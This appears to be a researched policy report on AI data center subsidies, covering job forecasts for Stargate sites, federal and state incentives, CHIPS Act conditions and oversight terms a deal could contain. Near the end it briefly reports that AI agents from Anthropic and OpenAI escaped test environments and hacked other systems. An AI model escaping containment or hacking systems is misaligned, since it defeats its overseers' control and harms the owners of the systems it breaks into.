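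The published method gives slightly fewer jobs than the number announced at the launch. Stargate's 10 gigawatts would be two such campuses. If both were in Texas, the state with the highest totals, adding every construction job to every operating job would give about 185,000. OpenAI left power plants and chip factories out of the model, and jobs there could make up the difference. But two months before the launch, OpenAI (2024) had forecast only "tens of thousands" of skilled-trade and other jobs, and the following June, OpenAI (2025) again referred to tens of thousands of skilled-trade jobs.

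| Announcement | Capacity | Jobs | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate launch, January 2025 | 10 gigawatts | "Hundreds of thousands" | Not stated |
| Oracle partnership, July 2025 | 4.5 gigawatts | Over 100,000 | Permanent, construction and indirect jobs together |
| Oracle sites, September 2025 | Over 5.5 gigawatts | Over 25,000 | Jobs on site |
| Effingham County, Georgia, July 2026 | 3.2 gigawatts | 400 | Long-term jobs, according to the county |
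| Pike County, Ohio, August 2026 | About 8 gigawatts | 35,000 and 2,500 | Construction jobs over six years, and long-term jobs |

OpenAI explained in *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025) what the July 2025 figure of 100,000 jobs included. Two months later, OpenAI (2025) estimated that a somewhat larger amount of capacity would create over 25,000 jobs on site and "tens of thousands" more across the country. Most of the 100,000 jobs would therefore be away from the data centers, where they are hard to count.

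The Ohio figures are the most useful because OpenAI (2026) separated construction from operation. The 2,500 long-term jobs equal 7 percent of the 35,000 construction jobs. Skinner (2026) similarly found in *How many jobs do data centers create?* that some projects keep fewer than a tenth as many workers after construction. The 35,000 figure is ambiguous. If each job lasted one year, the site would average fewer than 6,000 builders over the six years. If OpenAI means 35,000 people working throughout, the total is 210,000 job-years.

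OpenAI now expects to need far fewer permanent staff per megawatt than it did in 2024. Ohio's 2,500 jobs are about 31 per 100 megawatts, down from 80, while construction jobs per gigawatt have risen by more than half. In Georgia, *Effingham County Leaders Announce Landmark OpenAI Data Center Investment* puts long-term jobs at 400, or about 13 per 100 megawatts. Lannigan (2026), in *OpenAI Plans $20B Data Center in Effingham County*, reported that county leaders hoped for up to 1,000, which would match the Ohio ratio. At 400 jobs, the $20 billion investment is $50 million per job, a hundred times what Hyundai planned in Alabama, without adjusting for inflation. Investment per job may be even higher, since OpenAI's earlier estimate of $100 billion for 5 gigawatts suggests that the $20 billion leaves out most of the chips.

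A study for the ALFA Institute, a technology policy group founded by former House speaker Kevin McCarthy, estimated that $100 billion of data center construction would create 500,000 direct and indirect jobs over five years (Chalfant (2025), in *Data center investment could create half a million jobs, report says*). OpenAI's model gives about 40,000 construction-phase jobs for a $100 billion campus. The two estimates can be reconciled because most of the $100 billion in OpenAI's case goes to equipment, which its model excludes. If the 500,000 are job-years, they also amount to an average of only 100,000 jobs at any one time.

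OpenAI's labor needs also give reason to doubt that the construction jobs would be new. In a letter to the White House, Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, wrote that its five-year plans would need about 20 percent of the country's existing workers in skilled trades such as specialized electricians and mechanics. He presented this as an opportunity for Americans to train for good jobs, and over several years it may be. But if OpenAI needs a fifth of the existing workers, many will have to leave other projects, and its job model doesn't subtract the jobs lost there.

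### Federal land, loans and tax credits

States give most of the tax relief, but the federal government has offered several kinds of support since 2025. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). It directs the Commerce Department to start an initiative that could include loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements, which are advance commitments to buy a project's output. A data center, power project or chip plant can qualify with $500 million of committed investment or more than 100 megawatts of new electricity demand. Officials can also approve smaller projects on national security grounds or at their own discretion.

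The order commits no particular sum and never mentions jobs. It justifies the support on grounds of national security, economic prosperity and scientific leadership. It also makes large subsidies easier to give. Agencies must presume that aid covering less than half of a project's cost gives them no substantial control over it, so the aid alone doesn't trigger a federal environmental review.

The order also opens federal land to data centers. Part of the Ohio campus is on land the Department of Energy controls, at a former uranium enrichment plant, one of 16 federal sites the department had listed for AI projects, according to AP (2026). SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will build and own the campus, and OpenAI will lease it for 20 years. Federal land is a subsidy only if the government charges less than the land is worth. The land's biggest advantage may be speed, since OpenAI expects the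 first 800 megawatts in 2028, largely through existing power infrastructure.

Nvidia, which will supply the chips for the Ohio project, is carrying much of its financial risk. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia would cover up to $105 billion of any loss if SB Energy had to sell the site. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government could "backstop" the company's data center investments, then said the word had "muddied the point."

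OpenAI did ask for a tax credit in the October 2025 letter, in which Lehane proposed working with Congress to extend the chip manufacturing credit, now 35 percent, to AI data centers, AI servers and electricity grid parts. If all of Stargate's $500 billion had qualified, the credit would have cost $175 billion, on top of the immediate write-offs that companies can already take. At the Ohio staffing ratio, 10 gigawatts would bring about 3,100 permanent jobs, so the credit would cost about $56 million per promised job.

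In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the White House whether it planned to grant OpenAI's requests for federal support. Her letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), put OpenAI's losses in the first half of that year at $13.5 billion and warned that taxpayers could end up bearing its risks. She described the company's tax credit request correctly, but she also wrote that OpenAI wanted loan guarantees or grants under the Defense Production Act that could prop up its data centers. Lehane's letter for OpenAI had proposed that funding for manufacturers of goods such as transformers, copper and electrical steel. OpenAI would have benefited as their customer, but it hadn't requested the loans for itself.

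Congress does not appear to have extended the credit. In a May letter to congressional leaders, Lehane (2026) made OpenAI's next large request, for "strategic compute," a supply of chips, data centers and power dedicated to government use. He compared it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency oil stock, and did not mention employment.

### Brazil's incentives

Brazil's support for data centers has a clearer condition than the American order. A 2026 law created an optional special tax regime called Redata. According to Santos Filho, companies that join must use no more than 0.05 liters of water per kilowatt-hour, measured every year. Amazon's cloud business reported using 0.12 liters per kilowatt-hour worldwide in 2025.

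Brazil's job claim comes from an FGV Projetos forecast that 100 megawatts of data centers would create 12,560 jobs during construction and 1,860 permanent ones. Scaled to 100 megawatts, OpenAI's Ohio forecast would give about 855 construction jobs and 821 permanent ones, even though it also counts jobs at suppliers. Differences in wages, costs and the treatment of equipment could explain some of the fifteenfold gap in construction jobs. But a government that used these announcements to compare countries would be comparing forecasting methods more than data centers.

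Santos Filho also defends Brazilian data centers on grounds of digital sovereignty, because a country that processes its own data depends less on foreign companies. This argument doesn't rely on the job forecast. It resembles the American security argument, though Brazil buys much of its computing abroad.

### Job creation and forecasts of job loss

AI companies promise jobs from building data centers, but some of their leaders expect AI to eliminate many more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent. According to a more recent headline on Fortune's website, shown beside the explainer *What is the ‘Stargate’ AI project?* (Nolan, 2025), Microsoft's AI chief expected AI to automate all white-collar work within 18 months. The journalist Kelsey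 Piper called Stargate a jobs program, "but maybe not for humans," in Vox's *OpenAI’s new anti-jobs program*.

Both kinds of forecast could be true. Electricians in Pike County could be busy until 2032 while companies in other cities hire fewer junior analysts, and a job count for one group would leave out the other. Construction also comes first, so it could hide some of the early losses in national job figures.

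American unemployment was about 4 percent when Amodei spoke, so a rise to 10 percent would put roughly 10 million more people out of work. Even 300,000 Stargate jobs would offset only 3 percent of those losses, and most of the jobs would end with construction. Office workers would have trouble moving into the trades that are short of workers, and the study of American workers laid off after equipment tax breaks found no increase in retraining. However, the employment data so far show nothing like the rise Amodei forecast, and he has an interest in people believing that AI is powerful.

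OpenAI projected that a 5-gigawatt campus would earn $40 billion a year. Some of that would come from customers using the service for work they had been paying people to do. Suppose, as in the earlier tax example, that an employer spends $53,700 on AI to replace one worker who cost the same amount. Then $2.2 billion of such sales, about 5.5 percent of the campus's revenue, would displace 41,000 workers, equal to the model's entire estimate of jobs from running the campus in Ohio. This isn't an estimate of the net effect, because employers that save money or sell more because of AI would also hire. But if even this small share of revenue came from replacing workers, the job forecast would not be meaningful as a national total.

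Officials who promote these projects as job creation therefore need to say which jobs they mean. The buildout could create work for builders in southern Ohio even if Amodei's forecast is right, but in that case it would not raise total American employment unless AI also created millions of new jobs. OpenAI expects AI to "create new kinds of jobs and businesses," but it has not estimated how many.

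OpenAI's community benefits for Ohio show the same tension on a small scale. OpenAI values them, together with SB Energy's grant, at more than $160 million. About half of that is credits that let college students use Codex, OpenAI's software-writing tool. Students may gain useful skills, but Codex also does work that companies give to junior programmers, one of the groups in which the American payroll study found falling employment.

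### Security, competition with China and tax revenue

The security argument was already in use by 2024, and it has not replaced the job argument. That year OpenAI warned that infrastructure money would flow either to American-backed projects or to Chinese ones, and that there was "no third option." S&P Global (2025) noted that the Stargate launch stressed American leadership, jobs, reindustrialization and national security more than technical questions. Officials and companies have since changed how they combine these reasons for different audiences. Lehane's 2026 letter to Congress made only the security argument. For the Ohio site, the Department of Energy (2026) put new power and lower energy prices ahead of "thousands" of jobs, and also cited the global AI race.

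Local campaigns for AI data centers now lead with promises to protect residents from costs. OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026) begins with electricity rates and water, and reaches jobs only after community grants and tax revenue. Jamie DeLoach, a county commissioner, defended the project by citing its low water use, stable energy costs, school funding and openings for local businesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI plans 3.2-gigawatt data center in Georgia* (2026). Some county leaders say it could eliminate the county's property tax on homeowners, which voters would notice more easily than 400 jobs.

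National security can justify some public spending even if it creates no jobs. A government that wants to use AI for classified work needs computers it controls, and it can buy them, as it buys ships. This argument supports the strategic compute that Lehane asked for much better than it supports a tax credit for data centers that mainly serve paying customers. The Bloomberg opinion article *OpenAI’s Tax Subsidy Efforts Amount to Silicon Valley Socialism* argues that the patriotic framing disguises a subsidy for private infrastructure, and that Congress should tie any support to measurable public benefits.

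Competition with China is a stronger reason to subsidize commercial capacity, but only if the subsidy adds capacity that companies wouldn't otherwise build in the United States. OpenAI's statements make this doubtful. It received more than 300 site proposals from over 30 states, and it describes the Georgia project as "entirely privately funded," though that phrase doesn't rule out state tax exemptions. The best counterargument is that OpenAI was losing billions of dollars and depended on investors' confidence. If investors stopped funding it, a public subsidy might add capacity, but the public would also take on the risk that investors had refused.

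OpenAI also identifies electricity as the main obstacle. Lehane's 2025 letter compares the 429 gigawatts of generating capacity that China added in 2024 with 51 gigawatts in the United States. The gap in electricity generated is smaller, because most of China's new capacity was solar and wind, which run at full output only part of the time. If power limits American AI, a tax credit for data centers would increase competition for scarce electricity, while support for transformers and transmission lines would ease the shortage. OpenAI's argument therefore supports its requests for the grid better than its request for data centers.

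Competition with China does not justify a state tax exemption that mostly moves a data center from one state to another, because the country's position is the same whether the servers are in Ohio or Georgia. The state's taxpayers still bear the cost.

Tax revenue can justify a project for the county that receives it, as it has in Loudoun County, but the Ohio campus may generate far less than it would without exemptions. OpenAI expects the campus to generate "hundreds of millions of dollars" in state and local taxes over its lifetime. The site could hold hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Deutscher. At a 6 percent sales tax, $100 billion of chips would bring in $6 billion, so OpenAI's estimate is consistent with the reported value of the chips only if most of them are exempt.

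## What oversight of frontier AI could public support secure?

Officials who subsidize a project for its jobs have more reason to ask how many people the company will hire than what the facility is for. A state could waive hundreds of millions of dollars in sales tax on a data center without learning which AI models the operator will train there, how anyone will test them, or who will be responsible if one causes harm. If job forecasts narrow the review, officials would probably ask broader questions about projects they support for other reasons.

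State programs fit the first part of this argument. Their data center exemptions typically require a minimum investment and number of jobs, and the disclosure rules that states adopted in 2026 cover energy and water. Critics tend to raise similar concerns. In August 2026, Senator Raphael Warnock of Georgia visited the site of a proposed OpenAI data center and called for a statewide moratorium on construction. According to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026), he would lift it only for projects that don't raise water or electricity bills, don't pollute, and don't involve secrecy agreements or sweetheart deals. An operator could meet all of these conditions without disclosing anything about its models to the state.

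Federal officials who rarely mention jobs haven't asked much about AI models either. In July 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a 1-gigawatt AI data center at the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina. In its announcement, NNSA (2026) cited national security, energy costs and the global AI race, but not jobs. It said that any lease would need safety and security evaluations, which seem to concern the site and not the AI systems running there.

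The Department of Energy once asked companies what purpose a data center on its land would serve and whether research would take place there, in its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025). But when the department invited proposals for four sites that fall, it judged them on technical readiness, finances and permitting plans, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power*. Another law firm's summary, Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*, lists rapid deployment among the top priorities for the Idaho site. Officials seem to ask about what they want from a project, and the department wanted data centers built quickly.

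### The January 2025 order

President Biden made the clearest attempt to combine support for AI data centers with oversight of AI models. On January 14, 2025, in his last week in office, he signed Executive Order 14141, the White House's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). It directed the Defense and Energy departments each to look for at least three sites they could lease for "frontier AI data centers," meaning centers that can develop a model that roughly matches or surpasses the best of its time.

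Applicants would have had to describe the AI training they planned to do at the site, how they would secure it, and what labor standards they would follow. Officials would then have compared the proposals on many criteria, including whether a company paid prevailing wages, hired apprentices, and had a plan for "labor-related risks associated with the development and use of AI." The number of jobs was not among the criteria. The phrase "labor-related risks" could cover workers the AI displaces far from the site, whom local job forecasts leave out.

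The winners' leases would have required companies to follow federal security standards for their equipment, data and model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves and that a thief would need to copy the model. Companies would also have had to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, to cooperate on evaluating models for national security and other significant risks. They would have had to report their investors and offer the government access to their models for national security work, on terms at least as good as the market's.

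The evaluation term covered any model "developed, acquired, modified, run, or stored at the site," so a company could not have avoided the term by training a model in a private data center and then running it on federal land.

But the order required much less than a safety license. A company had to cooperate with evaluations, but its models didn't have to pass them, and the order gave the institute no power to delay a release. It didn't require anyone to publish the results, and it didn't settle who would pay for harm a model caused. Labor standards were a criterion for choosing winners but weren't among the listed lease terms. Officials could also leave out terms they judged inconsistent with national security or the public interest.

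Under the order, companies would have paid fair market value for the land and covered the cost of new power supplies, so it wasn't a subsidy in the usual sense. The order offered companies that accepted its conditions suitable sites, help with grid connections, and a goal of issuing every construction permit by the end of 2025.

The departments were supposed to choose winners by June 30, 2025, but in April the Energy Department was still collecting information. On July 23, President Trump revoked the January order through his *Executive Order on Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, which also offered builders financial support. The Energy Department invited its first proposals in September, so it appears that no company signed a lease on the January terms, and it remains unknown whether any would have.

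### What CHIPS Act grants required

The CHIPS Act grants are a better test because companies signed the agreements and received money. *Semiconductors* (2025), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, covers 40 projects by 19 companies that had won $30.9 billion in grants by July 2025.

Commerce Department officials asked what these factories were for. They gave the most weight to economic and national security. They checked who would buy the chips, whether particular weapons systems needed them, and what foreign ties the applicant had. Hiring plans, training and child care fell under one of the other five criteria. Officials also visited sites, interviewed potential customers, consulted the Defense Department and hired outside experts. A government can evidently review jobs and purpose together when the law requires it to.

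| Condition | What the awards required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Milestones | 161 targets for construction, equipment and production through 2033, with payment after proof | Companies had reported 24 complete by July 2025; officials dropped Intel's in August |
| Profit sharing | Companies on 27 projects would share profits above a threshold, with a median share of 22 percent | Officials generally expected no payments; they dropped Intel's |
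| Workforce | Officials judged hiring and training plans, and gave 13 companies $296 million for workforce programs | The new administration reviewed these rules; it dropped Intel's except where the law required them |
| Clawbacks | The government could recover money if a company missed certain terms | Officials dropped Intel's on $2.2 billion already paid |

Profit sharing was meant to discourage companies from understating their expected profits to argue for bigger grants. A company that earned far more than it had forecast would owe the government some of the extra. Officials set the thresholds well above the forecasts because they wanted honest numbers more than the money. States could use a similar rule for job forecasts, for example by shrinking a tax break in proportion to any shortfall in jobs.

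After the change of president, officials began rewriting the agreements. In *White House reviewing CHIPS Act awards, upcoming payments possibly delayed*, Tom's Hardware reported that GlobalWafers, a supplier, said the program was reviewing every grant agreement for conditions that conflicted with the president's policies. Axios (2025) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had looked for ways to target requirements the administration considered "woke," such as child care for workers. In June he confirmed that he was renegotiating the awards and said, "All the deals are getting better."

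Intel's agreement changed the most visibly. In August 2025 the government paid the company the remaining $5.7 billion of its grant early and received about 275 million shares, plus the right to buy more. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), the company certified that it had already spent at least $7.9 billion on eligible costs, and the department released it from the milestones, profit sharing and most workforce rules. Intel still can't spend the money on dividends or share buybacks, and it faces limits on expanding in certain foreign countries and on research with certain foreign partners.

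Most of the terms that survived came from the CHIPS Act itself, while most of those that disappeared were ones officials had negotiated. This suggests that conditions are more likely to survive in a law than in a contract or an executive order. But Intel is only one of 19 companies, and the government received shares in return for giving up its conditions. GAO's review ends before the change, so it doesn't show what happened to the other agreements.

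### A halt until Congress acts

Some members of Congress want to use data center construction as leverage. On March 25, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's office, calls it a "reasonable pause" in AI development. The bill would stop companies from building or expanding data centers until "legislation is enacted that safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence."

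*Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office, lists what that legislation would have to achieve. AI products would have to be safe and effective, workers would have to share in the economic gains, and data centers could not raise utility prices or damage communities and the environment. The bill would also ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without equivalent laws, and make operators report their financing, energy and water use, and workers' pay. The required reports don't cover the models an operator trains.

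A company couldn't escape this moratorium by refusing a subsidy or moving to another state, and the export ban would make it harder to build abroad. But existing data centers could keep running, so companies could still train models in them. The bill also puts more pressure on Congress than on the companies, because construction would stay frozen if lawmakers couldn't agree on a safety law. Supporters may see that as an incentive to compromise, while opponents may see it as the main danger.

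The bill had not passed either chamber by early December. WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described it as unlikely to advance when its sponsors announced it. It has gained support since the November elections, in which Democrats won both chambers. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reported that on November 17 a group of current and incoming House Democrats called for its passage. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had called for his own moratorium the week before. But the bill will expire if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it, and President Trump, whose administration has promoted data centers, could veto the new version.

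Matt Hasan, an economist quoted by Newsweek, said that the lawmakers who want accountability from data center companies are different from those prepared to halt construction nationally. A dispute over a milder bill supports him. The House passed a measure to protect households from data centers' energy costs, but a Senate Democrat blocked it because it didn't go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*.

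### What support can buy

A government that wants to attach conditions to its support has the most to offer before construction, when the company still needs land, permits, power and a tax agreement. Once the data center is built, the company can't move it, so a state can raise taxes with less risk of driving the company away. Economists call this the obsolescing bargain, and Virginia's new electricity tax is arguably an example. But the company can move an AI training run to another data center much more easily. A condition about models therefore has to apply wherever the company trains them, and the company is most likely to agree to that before it receives the support.

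Data centers also help officials know whom to ask, because a campus that uses as much power as a city is hard to hide, while a model's weights can be stolen on a few storage drives. Officials would still need the operator's records to learn what the servers are doing.

Public money gives officials a fair reason to demand those records. Companies that applied for chip grants handed over customer lists, financial information and maps of their supply chains. Officials could reasonably require a data center operator asking for a nine-figure tax break to say whether it will use the site to train frontier models.

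Opponents of conditional support reply that the subsidies are too small to win many concessions. State incentives come to about 2 percent of construction spending in counties with hyperscale data centers, whereas the chip grants covered a median of 14.2 percent of a project's capital cost, before tax credits. In OpenAI's 2024 forecast, a $100 billion campus would earn $40 billion a year and cost $28 billion a year to run. A 2 percent subsidy would be worth $2 billion, which the campus would earn in two months after running costs. If a condition delayed the opening by more than two months, the company would do better to refuse the money.

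That objection is strong only against demanding conditions. Sharing test results with a federal laboratory might cost a company a few million dollars, which a $2 billion subsidy could easily cover. By the same arithmetic, a grid connection that arrives two months early is worth as much as the whole subsidy. The sites and faster permits in the January order could therefore have secured more oversight than a state tax exemption can.

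Companies can avoid a subsidy's conditions by turning down the money, and Microsoft has stopped seeking local tax breaks. A conditional subsidy could also miss the companies that most need testing. Companies with good safety practices would accept the tests because they expected to pass, while a company with something to hide would pay full tax and avoid them.

Many local officials also couldn't judge the answers, because a county development agency is unlikely to employ anyone who can tell whether a model could help someone attack a power grid. The January order avoided this problem by leaving evaluations to a specialist institute instead of the departments that managed the land. A county could similarly require a company to take part in federal testing, as long as federal testing exists.

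The most basic objection to making safety tests a condition of subsidies is that a dangerous model is just as dangerous if its developer gets no tax break. If a test is necessary for public safety, it should apply to every company that builds such models. Paying companies to comply implies that they are free to decline, and governments don't pay airlines to accept safety inspections. Conditions on subsidies make more sense for information and security measures that the law doesn't yet require.

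### Direct oversight in late 2026

In the United States, direct oversight of models is officially voluntary. A June 2026 executive order called for a framework for companies to give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of a model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

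So federal officials don't need a subsidy to gain power over a model, but the public can't easily see how they use that power. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration would not disclose how the testing framework works. A subsidy agreement could be more open, since a legislature can require its publication as a condition of funding.

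The European Union has firmer rules, which companies can't avoid by refusing a subsidy. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale, and fine their providers up to 3 percent of global revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to an August report in The Next Web. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion.

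The European rules may not fully cover AI models before release. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, whose AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such testing, The Next Web reported in October. The January order's evaluation term would have covered models that a company developed or stored on federal land, including unreleased ones. Conditions on data centers could be most useful before release, since a company may run a powerful model internally for months before customers see it.

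Neither system fully settles who pays when a model causes harm. At a Senate hearing this year, Senator Hawley asked experts "who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" He had opened an investigation of OpenAI after a July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Regulators with a financial stake

Public ownership of AI companies has support from both parties, and President Trump and Senator Sanders have both expressed interest in it (PYMNTS, *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes*, 2026). In July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had floated the idea of leading AI companies giving 5 percent of their equity to American sovereign funds. Some critics worry that a government that profits from AI companies will hesitate to regulate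 them. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) also noted that such a stake would raise questions about regulatory conflicts.

The direct financial incentive may be smaller than it sounds. The federal government already takes 21 percent of corporate profits in tax, so a 5 percent stake would increase its financial interest in those profits by less than a quarter. The political incentive could be larger, because a share price can fall within minutes of a regulator's announcement, and opponents could blame the official responsible.

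Intel's deal is the closest evidence, but it is inconclusive. The government gave up most of its conditions on the day it became a shareholder, but officials had been trying to remove some of them for months. Ownership also gave the government little oversight. Intel announced that the stake was passive, with no board seat or information rights, and that the government would vote with the board on most matters. If the government took 5 percent of an AI company on those terms, it would gain no right to information about the company's models.

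Local governments may have a stronger conflict of interest even without owning shares. Loudoun County, Virginia, gets nearly a third of its tax revenue from data centers, so a rule that drove them away would force the county to raise other taxes or cut services. That is a reason to leave decisions about model safety to a government whose budget depends less on any one site.

### Terms a deal could contain

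The table lists terms that officials could attach to land, permits, tax relief or loans, and who would be best placed to enforce them.

| Term | Who could enforce it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether the site will train frontier models, run them for customers, or do neither, and report changes | The state agency that grants the exemption | A developer may not have a tenant when it signs |
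| Meet security standards for model weights | A federal agency acting as landlord or lender; a state through outside auditors | The company may keep copies elsewhere |
| Submit models for testing, including unreleased ones | Federal specialists; a state could require proof of participation | Someone still has to act on the results |
| Report serious incidents within a set number of days | Federal or state agencies | The contract must define "serious" |
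| Carry insurance for harm from models run at the site | A state or Congress, through the courts | Investigators may struggle to trace harm to one site |
| Pay for new power supply and limit water use | State utility regulators and local permit offices | These terms don't address risks from the models |
| Report construction and permanent jobs separately | State auditors | The count leaves out jobs lost elsewhere |

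The agreement should bind the company that uses the computing power as well as the one that owns the building. At the Ohio campus, for example, SB Energy will own the data center and OpenAI will lease it, so a promise from SB Energy alone might not cover OpenAI's models.

Officials would also have to withhold some of the support until the company complied. The chip program paid companies after they proved that they had reached a milestone. Pennsylvania once collected the sales tax and then refunded it. A state could do the same, but pay the refund only after receiving that year's reports. Brazil's Redata program shows that a law can attach a yearly measurement to a data center tax break, although it measures water.

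The Savannah River lease could be an early test. Amentum's selection in July allowed negotiations to begin, and officials could use them to add security and evaluation terms like those in the January order, though no law requires them to.
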